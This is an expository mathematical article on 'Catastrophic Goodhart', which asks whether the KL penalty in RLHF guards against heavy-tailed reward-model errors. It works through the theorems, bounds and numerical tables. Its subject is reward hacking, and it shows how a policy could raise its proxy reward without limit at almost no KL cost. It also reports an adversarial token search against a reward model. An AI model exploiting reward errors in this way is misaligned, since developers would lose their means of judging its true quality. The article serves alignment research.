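# Catastrophic Goodhart: whether a KL penalty protects RLHF against heavy-tailed reward errors

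## What the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements as scores, and then train the language model to score highly. The predictions contain errors, and heavy training can teach the language model to exploit them instead of improving its outputs. To limit this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution is from the starting model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, roughly one in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly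 than exponentially. Some models can then reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

### From human judgements to a score

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI started with a language model they had trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and gathered about 64,000 comparisons.

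Next they trained a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number, or score, for each summary. Training fits the scores to the labellers' choices by modelling the probability that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A summary that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. This formula depends only on the difference between scores and doesn't limit how high a score can go.

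The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

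In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, so a language model is a policy. The base policy, π0, is the model before reinforcement learning, and π is the policy that training produces. Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, U.

### Measuring and pricing the departure

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log ratio of new to base probability:

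KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a prompt allows only two outputs. The base policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and after training each has probability 0.5. The log ratio is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for B and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for A. Weighting each by its new probability gives a divergence of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 nats. If B's probability had instead risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence would be only 0.014 nats. B would be ten times as probable as before, but its log ratio would get little weight in the average because the new policy would produce it only 1% of the time.

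Training then maximises

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under the new policy and β, the penalty coefficient, is the amount of reward given up per nat. In the first example let A score 0 and B score 1. With β = 10 the best policy barely moves: it produces B 10.9% of the time, up from 10%. With β = 1 the figure is 23%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.96%. (These come from reweighting each output's base probability by exp(U/β), a step known as exponential tilting.) A large β therefore keeps the base policy almost as it was, and a small β leaves the proxy reward to decide nearly everything.

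Summing over all possible texts is impossible in practice, so the training code samples an output, computes the difference between its log probabilities under the two policies, and subtracts β times that difference from its reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often spread this penalty over the individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model outputs one at a time, while the reward model's score is given only at the end.

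Choosing β is partly trial and error. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore picked a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy overshot the target and lowered it when the policy fell short. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, in continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the new policy's outputs are, in the geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable as under the original model.

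### Why staying close should help

Some of a reward model's errors come from the people who supply the data. When choosing the best of four texts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Random guessing would give 25%. This kind of noise averages out with enough comparisons, but errors from a shortcut that labellers share do not. The summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers still preferred the results to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

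Other errors arise because developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons between outputs of the starting model, and reinforcement learning then changes what the model produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that more data of the same kind does not fix this. A reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the version that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the trained model's outputs, even with unlimited comparisons. The problem also grows with training, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that optimisation itself changes the region in which the reward model has to extrapolate. The survey *Enhancing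 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward and weak independent support.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy near π0, so that its outputs resemble those the labellers judged to train the reward model. For such outputs, a higher score probably reflects better quality. An alternative is to keep collecting fresh comparisons as the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found this important for summarisation, but it complicated their software and made the labellers' work hard to check. A KL penalty needs no new labels, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones and doesn't correct the flawed reward. Wang and colleagues make roughly this complaint.

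The weakness in this argument is that KL divergence measures closeness on average. As the two-output example shows, a policy can be 0.014 nats from the base policy and still produce, one time in a hundred, an output of a kind that the comparisons hardly covered. The penalty also doesn't rule out any output. Language models give every string of tokens some positive probability, as Ackermann and colleagues note, so the penalty discourages outlandish outputs but still allows them. Whether these rare outputs matter depends on how large the reward model's errors on them can get.

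The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, a benefit that both Stiennon and colleagues and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) emphasise. It helps to keep the text fluent and on topic, and some researchers find that it makes training more stable, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

Not every training run in 2026 uses the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the penalty as standard with a learned reward model, but reports that many developers drop it when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem. The published recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, which act as agents over many steps with software tools, also have no KL penalty. Lambert explains that the penalty has a smaller role because checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation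 than reward models are. Reward errors are therefore most concerning where a learned model still supplies the score.

### Goodhart's law and the size of errors

Call the real quality of an output, by the designers' own standard, its true utility, V. The error X is whatever the proxy reward adds to it or takes away:

U = V + X.

Writing U = V + X assumes nothing, because X is defined as U − V. We make assumptions when we specify how X is distributed or whether it tends to be high where V is high.

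Goodhart's law is a general warning about proxies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing universities, but the law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a racing videogame in which an agent trained on a badly chosen reward scored highly without completing the course. In the notation above, U went up because X did. Researchers call it overoptimisation when true utility falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

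How much X can raise U depends on the upper tail of X's distribution under π0, that is, on how often the base policy's outputs have very large errors. The distribution is light-tailed if the average of exp(λX) is finite for some λ > 0, which makes large values at least exponentially rare. It is heavy-tailed if that average is infinite for every λ > 0, in which case the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The same definitions apply to U and V.

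Four textbook distributions show how wide the gap is. The normal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential has mean 1, the lognormal is e raised to that normal variable, and the Pareto exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 | Average of exp(λX) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10⁸⁸ | finite for every λ | light |
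| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | finite for λ below 1 | light |
| Lognormal | 1 in 94 | 1 in 730 | infinite for every λ above 0 | heavy |
| Pareto | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | infinite for every λ above 0 | heavy |

(The figures for the normal distribution are accurate only to an order of magnitude.) Adult heights within one sex are close to normally distributed, so nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person in a large crowd. Large fortunes are closer to a Pareto distribution, so one person who joins a group may own more than everyone else in it combined.

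Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if, for every t above 0, e^(tx) times the probability that X exceeds x goes to infinity as x grows. This definition is slightly stricter because it excludes some tails that thin out irregularly, but the two definitions agree on everything in the table. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

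### The question

If a trained policy π has a small KL(π‖π0) and a high average proxy reward, what can we conclude about its average true utility?

Proxy reward U is true utility V plus an error X, so E[U] = E[V] + E[X], and any gain in average proxy reward over the base policy is the sum of a gain in true utility and a gain in error. The KL penalty works as intended if a small divergence keeps the average error near its value under the base policy, because nearly all of a large gain in proxy reward must then come from true utility. But if the average error can grow without limit while the divergence stays small, a high proxy reward with a small divergence does not guarantee any gain in true utility.

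Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa wrote about the problem in forum posts from May 2023, first studying what happens when one selects outputs with a high U and later turning to RLHF with a KL penalty. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI, they developed the work into a paper, which was released in July 2024 and appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They concluded that whether the penalty protects against reward errors depends on how heavy the tails of the distributions are. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit as their divergence from the base policy shrinks to zero, but whose true utility ends up no higher than the base policy's. They called this failure to improve true utility catastrophic Goodhart. If error and true utility are both light-tailed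 and independent of each other, and true utility has no upper limit, they found that the true utility of the best policy under the penalty grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The open-source reward models they tested looked light-tailed. But they doubted that real errors are independent of quality, and they held that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

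## What a KL penalty guarantees when errors have light tails

If the error in the proxy reward has a light upper tail, a small KL divergence limits how far the average error can rise. This limit applies to every policy, whatever algorithm produced it, and requires no assumption about how error relates to true utility. If error and true utility are independent and both have tails thinner than exponential, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has higher true utility than the base policy, and lowering the penalty weight β raises its true utility towards the highest value possible.

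### A ceiling on any average

Let Y be any quantity that depends on the output, such as the error X or the proxy reward U. Let Q be the distribution of outputs before training and P the distribution afterwards. For every λ above 0 at which the average of exp(λY) under Q is finite,

E_P[Y] ≤ ( KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(λY)] ) / λ.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The second term in the bracket depends only on the base distribution, so the distribution of Y before training and the divergence together determine an upper bound on Y's average after training.

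The proof is short, and *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, sets it out in this form. Multiply each output's base probability by exp(λY), then divide by Z = E_Q[exp(λY)] so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Call the result Q_λ. From the definition of KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q_λ) = KL(P‖Q) − λ·E_P[Y] + log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0, and rearranging it gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when P is Q_λ. Therefore, no method can raise the average of Y further at the same KL divergence than exponential tilting, the reweighting that produced Q_λ.

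Each λ gives a valid ceiling, so we can use the lowest ceiling. Suppose Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the base policy. The average of exp(λY) is 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1. At a divergence of 1 nat, λ = 0.5 gives a ceiling of (1 + log 2)/0.5 = 3.39. The best choice, λ = 0.68, lowers it to 3.15.

Kwa and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 2. If Y has a light tail, bounding the divergence also bounds Y's average, and the gain over the base average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The bound on the average follows directly from the inequality, because a light tail means that the inequality gives a finite bound for at least one λ.

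To show that the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero, we can measure Y from its base average, so that E_Q[Y] = 0. The slope of log E_Q[exp(λY)] at λ = 0 equals this average, so it is also zero, and the logarithm shrinks faster than λ as λ approaches zero. To keep the gain below 0.01, we can choose λ small enough that log E_Q[exp(λY)]/λ is below 0.005. Any divergence below 0.005λ then adds less than 0.005 to the bound on the gain. The same argument works for any other tolerance.

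The printed proof instead uses Lagrange multipliers to show that the extreme case is an exponential tilt. It then infers that the tilted average is finite because the tail is light, and concludes by continuity. That inference has a gap, because a strong enough tilt of an exponential tail has an infinite average. The Donsker–Varadhan argument avoids this gap because it needs a finite exponential moment at only one positive λ.

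A light upper tail limits only how much the average of Y can increase. To limit how much it can decrease, we apply the inequality to −Y, which requires a light lower tail too. If extremely bad outputs are common enough to make the lower tail of true utility heavy, a policy with a very small KL divergence from the base policy can still have much lower average utility.

### The square-root law

Some distributions have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's. Statisticians call Y sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

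log E_Q[exp(λ(Y − E_Q[Y]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Any quantity confined to a range of width b meets it with σ = b/2. Under this condition the inequality limits the gain in Y to KL/λ + λσ²/2. The sum is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where its two terms are equal, and the result is

E_P[Y] − E_Q[Y] ≤ σ√(2·KL(P‖Q)).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that this ceiling applies to the reward in RLHF. He wanted to explain why average reward in earlier experiments had grown roughly in proportion to √KL. He pointed out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling if the base policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, because the ceiling depends only on those rewards and the KL divergence.

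Doubling the ceiling on the reward gain takes four times the divergence. With σ = 1, the reward can rise by at most 0.14 at 0.01 nats, 4.5 at 10 nats and 8.9 at 40 nats. In the example where A scores 0 and B scores 1, σ is 0.5, and the policy that raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51 nats. The reward can then rise by at most 0.505, and it actually rises by 0.4.

These figures are for a single prompt. If σ is the same for every prompt, the ceiling also applies to the gain and divergence averaged over all prompts, because the average of several numbers' square roots never exceeds the square root of the numbers' average.

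Because U = V + X, a limit on the gain in error also gives a guarantee about true utility. If X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_X,

gain in V ≥ gain in U − σ_X√(2·KL).

Suppose σ_X = 1 and the trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 8 nats. Then error can account for at most 4 points of any increase in proxy reward. If the proxy reward rose by 6, true utility rose by at least 2. If it rose by 3, error could explain the whole increase, and true utility might have fallen.

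This guarantee holds even when error depends on quality. But using it requires a value for σ_X, and developers usually observe only U. To estimate σ_X, they would need trusted evaluations of a sample of the base policy's outputs, and they would have to extrapolate from that sample to errors too rare to appear in it.

### The best policy under the penalty

The same algebra identifies the policy that RLHF is trying to reach. Put λ = 1/β and Y = U, so that Z = E_π0[exp(U/β)], and define

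π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

For every policy π, the training objective then satisfies

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. So if Z is finite, π* is the only optimum, with objective value β·log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for agents that act over many steps.

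Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update in which π0 is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, training with a KL penalty approximates a fixed target distribution, and β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. They acknowledged that their account did not yet explain the square-root pattern.

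In the two-output example with β = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1e = 1.172. The best policy produces B 23% of the time and has a divergence of 0.073 nats, so its objective is 0.232 − 0.073 = 0.159, which is log 1.172.

The formula for π* also gives the exact gain in proxy reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, took the logarithm of π*/π0, averaged it under each of the two policies and subtracted. They obtained

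E_π*[U] − E_π0[U] = β·( KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) ).

When U is normal under the base policy, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL), so the best policy reaches the square-root upper bound.

Actual training can fall well short of the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated this limit for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Three widely used training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed substantially below it at every divergence tested. The comparison measures how efficiently the algorithms raise the reward they were given, but not whether true utility also rises.

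The researchers estimated these limits before any training, using only the base policy's outputs. Fewer than a thousand outputs per prompt were typically enough, but the estimates settled more slowly when β was small, because a few high-scoring outputs can then dominate the average of exp(U/β). With a small β, the true average may also be infinite. A sample average is always finite, so a finite estimate does not prove that an optimum exists.

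### Where the optimum disappears

When Z is infinite, no policy is optimal because the objective has no upper bound. Consider the policy that is optimal when the reward is capped at m. The uncapped reward is at least as high, so this policy's objective under the uncapped reward is at least β·log E_π0[exp(min(U, m)/β)], which grows without limit as m rises. The supremum of the objective is therefore β·log Z, whether Z is finite or infinite.

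Z is finite for every β above 0 when rewards are normal, and infinite for every β when they are heavy-tailed. Exponential tails fall between these cases. If the chance that U exceeds x is exp(−cx) for every positive x, then Z is c/(c − 1/β) when β is above 1/c, and infinite otherwise.

When c = 1, the base policy's average reward is 1, and tilting raises it to β/(β − 1) while keeping the distribution exponential.

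| β | Average reward of the best policy | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.6 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95 |
| 1 or lower | no best policy | – |

A policy whose rewards are exponential with mean m has a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m. At β = 1 its objective is 1 + log m, which grows slowly but without bound. The objective has a maximum when β is 1.01, but lowering β to 0.99 removes it.

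This is still much milder than catastrophic Goodhart, because the divergence grows with the reward. At 10 nats, no policy can have an average reward above 13.6. A developer who fixes the divergence and adjusts β to match never needs to lower β to 1, since values above 1 cover every divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that capping the divergence and penalising it give the same set of best policies.

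An exponential tail allows far larger gains than a normal one. The table below compares the largest possible gain for two rewards that both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Divergence (nats) | Largest gain, normal reward | Largest gain, exponential reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 14 | 105 |

At small divergences the two hardly differ, but at large ones the exponential reward gains about one point per nat. Mroueh's upper bound for such tails adds a term proportional to KL to the square-root term. For this exponential reward the bound is √(2·KL) + KL, or 14.5 at 10 nats, compared with a true maximum of 12.6. He presents thicker tails as a way to raise the limit on what training can achieve. This helps if true utility has the thick tail, but if the error has it, the higher limit just allows more error.

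*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies these cases by an exponent θ, where the tail falls roughly as exp(−x^θ). Sub-Gaussian tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1.

The divergence needed for high scores helps explain the change at θ = 1. A policy that always scores above x needs a divergence of about x^θ nats, so it gains about x^(1−θ) points per nat. As x grows, this gain per nat falls if θ > 1, stays constant if θ = 1, and rises if θ < 1. When θ < 1, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no upper bound, because the moment generating function is infinite for every λ > 0.

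### Independent errors

An upper bound on error does not guarantee that true utility will rise. Kwa and colleagues address this in Theorem 4, under which the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β falls. As printed, the theorem assumes only that X and V are both light-tailed, that V has no upper limit and that U has a continuous distribution.

The statement needs two further conditions. First, X and V must be independent under the base policy. The theorem omits this assumption, but it appears in the heading above the theorem and in the paper's later discussion. Without it, the conclusion can be false. For example, if X = −2V, the proxy reward is −V, so training lowers quality. Second, the averages of exp(tX) and exp(tV) must be finite for every t above 0. Otherwise, no best policy exists once β is small enough.

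With both conditions in place, the proof is simple. The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), and

exp((X + V)/β) = exp(X/β)·exp(V/β).

Independence means that the base probability of any pair of values for X and V is also a product, with one factor for each. The reweighted distribution therefore splits in the same way. One factor tilts V by exp(V/β), the other tilts X by exp(X/β), and neither affects the other. The average true utility of the best policy is

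E_π*[V] = E_π0[V·exp(V/β)] / E_π0[exp(V/β)],

and the error does not appear in it.

This average always rises as β falls. Its rate of change with respect to 1/β is the variance of V under the tilted policy, which is positive unless V is constant. To see how high it goes, imagine training on V itself. The best policy would have the same distribution of V, and its objective would be β·log E_π0[exp(V/β)]. The average of V is at least as large as that objective, because the penalty only subtracts. For any level m that V sometimes exceeds, keeping only the outputs above m in the average gives

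E_π*[V] ≥ m − β·log( 1 / P_π0(V > m) ).

Suppose one base output in a thousand has a true utility V above 3. At β = 0.1, the best policy's average true utility is at least 3 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 2.3. As β falls to zero, the subtracted term vanishes, so the average eventually passes any level that V can exceed. The average therefore grows without limit if V has no upper limit, and approaches 10 if V's upper limit is 10. The proof does not require U to be continuous.

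The printed proof splits outputs at the median proxy reward and writes the average of V as half the average below the median plus half the average above it. The last step is circular because it assumes that the average of V under the best policy goes to infinity, which is the claim being proved. The result is still correct under the conditions given here.

The condition on exponential averages also matters in practice. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X be an independent exponential error with mean 1. Both are light-tailed. The best policy exists only for β above 1, where its average true utility is 1/β. Lowering β to 1.01 brings true utility to 0.99 and the average error to 101, at a divergence of 96 nats. As the developer allows more divergence, the best policy's average true utility keeps rising but stays below 1, even though V has no upper limit.

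When the error has thinner tails and is independent of V, training on the flawed proxy at a given β produces exactly the same average true utility as training on V would. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for the true utility lost by training on a proxy, and it gives a loss of exactly zero in this case, whatever the error's size. The error enters their formula through exp(X/β), from which they conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error, but that conclusion does not hold for independent errors at fixed β. An independent error instead increases the KL divergence, which is the sum of a part from tilting V and a part from tilting X.

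Even when the theorem applies, the limit β → 0 is a poor goal for a language model because the policy collapses onto its highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse would be undesirable even with a perfect reward.

### The cost of error when everything is normal

Let V and X be independent and normal under the base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by exp(v/β) moves its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. This shift has a divergence of σ²/(2β²). For the best policy, therefore,

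E[V] = σ_V²/β, E[X] = σ_X²/β, and KL = (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²).

Increasing σ_X at a fixed β increases the KL divergence but doesn't change average true utility. With σ_V = 1 and β = 0.5, average true utility is 2 for any σ_X, while the divergence is 2 nats if there is no error, 4 nats if σ_X = 1 and 20 nats if σ_X = 3.

Developers who target a divergence instead of a β see the cost as lost quality. Eliminating β from the formulas gives

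E[V] = σ_V√(2·KL) · σ_V/√(σ_V² + σ_X²).

The first factor is what a perfect reward would achieve. The second is the correlation between proxy reward and true utility under the base policy. At 10 nats with σ_V = 1, the results are:

| σ_X | β | Average true utility | Average error | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
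| 10 | 2.25 | 0.4 | 44.5 | 44.9 |

The noisiest proxy produces the highest proxy score but the smallest gain in true utility. With σ_X = 3, 90% of the divergence goes into raising the error. True utility is still above its base value of 0 in every row, and it keeps growing with √KL however far training goes. Normal, independent errors therefore cannot produce overoptimisation. Experiments do find overoptimisation, however, which is one reason Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

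## Why the guarantee fails when the reward has heavy tails

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no upper bound on the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity, and Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that no other argument can derive one from a limit on KL divergence. If Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, some distribution P has a mean above M and a divergence KL(P‖Q) below ε.

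### Moving a little probability a long way

The proof constructs P explicitly. Let Y have distribution Q, shifted so that E_Q[Y] = 0. Let c be roughly the gain, let t be a threshold far above c, and let q be the probability under Q that Y exceeds t. The new distribution P_t raises this probability from q to p = c/t. It multiplies the probability of every value above t by p/q and of every other value by (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the total is still 1.

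To find the gain, let H be the average under Q of the values above t, and L the average of the rest. The mean was qH + (1 − q)L and is now pH + (1 − p)L, so

gain = (p − q)(H − L).

H is greater than t because it averages values that are all greater than t. L is at most 0 because the overall average is 0 and H is positive. The gain is therefore at least (c/t − q)·t = c − tq. Because Q has a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows, so the gain stays at least about c however large t gets.

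The cost is just as easy to compute, because the ratio of new to base probability takes only two values:

KL(P_t‖Q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For large t, p is greater than q and the second term is negative. The first term is (c/t)·log(c/(tq)). Since c/t is below 1,

KL(P_t‖Q) ≤ (c/t)·log(1/q).

This is the first step of the proof that uses the heavy tail. By Kwa and colleagues' definition, e^(at)·q goes to infinity for every a above 0. Once t is large enough, q is greater than e^(−at), so log(1/q) is less than at and the KL divergence is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. We finish the proof by choosing c larger than the required rise in the mean, then increasing t until the KL divergence is below ε.

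The argument also works under the looser definition of a heavy tail, which requires only that exp(λY) have an infinite mean for every λ > 0. Under this definition, log(1/q)/t may not converge to zero as t grows, but we can still choose arbitrarily large thresholds t at which it is as close to zero as we like.

### A tail that falls as the cube

Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Values above t average 1.5t in this distribution, so with c = 10 the gain is about 15, which is 1.5 times what the proof guarantees.

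| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require, by the square-root law, a KL divergence of 15²/2 = 112.5 nats.

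In the last row, outputs above the threshold become ten trillion times as probable as before. KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, which is only 30, by the probability that the new policy produces such an output, which is 1 in 100,000. Someone who read a thousand outputs from this policy would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing that distinguished it from the base policy.

The gain in average reward can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues show this for a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability also falls as 1/x³. They raise the probability of exceeding t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. With the 1/x³ reward, the same choice gives a gain of about 24 and a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats at t = 1,000,000. At t = 10¹⁵, the gain is 1,500 and the KL divergence is less than 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

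Power laws are an extreme case of heavy tails, but the theorem also covers much milder ones. The next table gives the KL divergence needed to make the reward exceed t with probability 10/t. In every row, this change adds at least about 10 to the average reward.

| Chance of exceeding x | Cost at t = 1,000 (nats) | Cost at t = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Lognormal | 0.21 | 0.0009 |
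| exp(−√x) | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| exp(−x) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

The exponential tail is the boundary case. Its log(1/q) equals t, which cancels the factor 1/t in the KL divergence, so moving the threshold further out does not reduce the divergence. For light tails, exponential tilting achieves the same gain with less KL divergence than this construction. A gain of 10 takes 7.6 nats with tilting under the exponential distribution and 50 nats under the normal.

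Zhang and colleagues give a related example with finitely many options. A rule chooses one of n independent scores, each of which exceeds x with probability exp(−√x). It picks the highest with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks one at random. They measure the influence of the scores on the choice by mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of scores and choice and the distribution they would have if the two were independent. With a million scores, the mutual information is 0.74 nats and the chosen score averages about 17, compared with 2 for a random pick. With a trillion scores, the mutual information is only 0.84 nats, but the average is 31. As n increases, the average grows without limit, while the mutual information never exceeds 1 nat.

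Zhang and colleagues trace catastrophic Goodhart to exponential tilting, which can put too much probability on extreme rewards. But with a heavy tail, the tilted distribution doesn't exist. The policies in Theorem 1 require only a cruder change, which scales one region's probability up and the other's down.

### Reward relative to surprisal

The surprisal of an output is the negative natural log of its probability under the base policy, measured in nats. An output that the base policy produces once in a million samples has a surprisal of about 13.8 nats. Roughly, an output is worth exploiting when its reward is large relative to its surprisal.

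Where the penalised objective has an optimum, the rule is exact. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compared two outputs under the best policy π*:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) ) + ( U(y₁) − U(y₂) )/β.

A rarer output therefore overtakes a more common one when its extra reward exceeds β times its extra surprisal. In one simulation, two groups of good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the higher-reward group had 1.9 nats more surprisal. By this formula, the best policy switches to the rarer group once β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

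Suppose one output has a surprisal of 20 nats and every other output scores 0. At β = 0.1, the break-even reward is 2. If the output scores 1, the best policy produces it less than once in 20,000 times. If it scores 3, the best policy produces almost nothing else.

When the reward has a heavy tail, the reward per nat of surprisal has no upper limit. If the tail falls as 1/x³, exceeding 1,000 has a surprisal of 20.7 nats, so the reward is about 48 points per nat. Exceeding 1,000,000 has a surprisal of 41.4 nats, so the reward is about 24,000 points per nat. Whatever β is, some rewards are therefore large enough to exceed β times their surprisal, and even larger rewards exceed it by more.

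A high reward is not enough to overcome the KL penalty, as an adversarial search by Kwa and colleagues illustrates. They searched for token sequences that scored well with Starling 7B-alpha, an open-source reward model. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for outputs of the base policy, Llama 2-chat, but its surprisal under that policy was 1,340 nats. If a policy produces one fixed output a small fraction α of the time, and the base policy almost never does, the KL divergence is approximately α times (surprisal + log α). At α = 1%, that is 13.35 nats for an increase of 0.019 in average reward. (The paper gives 0.026, which does not match its reported scores.) For the reward gain to offset the penalty at β = 0.1, the sequence would have had to score about 134 points more than the average output.

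However, a calculation from a single text can overstate the KL divergence required. The policies in Theorem 1 raise the probability of every output with reward above t by the same factor, so their KL divergence depends only on the surprisal of the whole group. If a thousand equally likely texts score about the same, spreading the probability over all of them adds 6.9 nats less KL divergence per use than always writing the same one.

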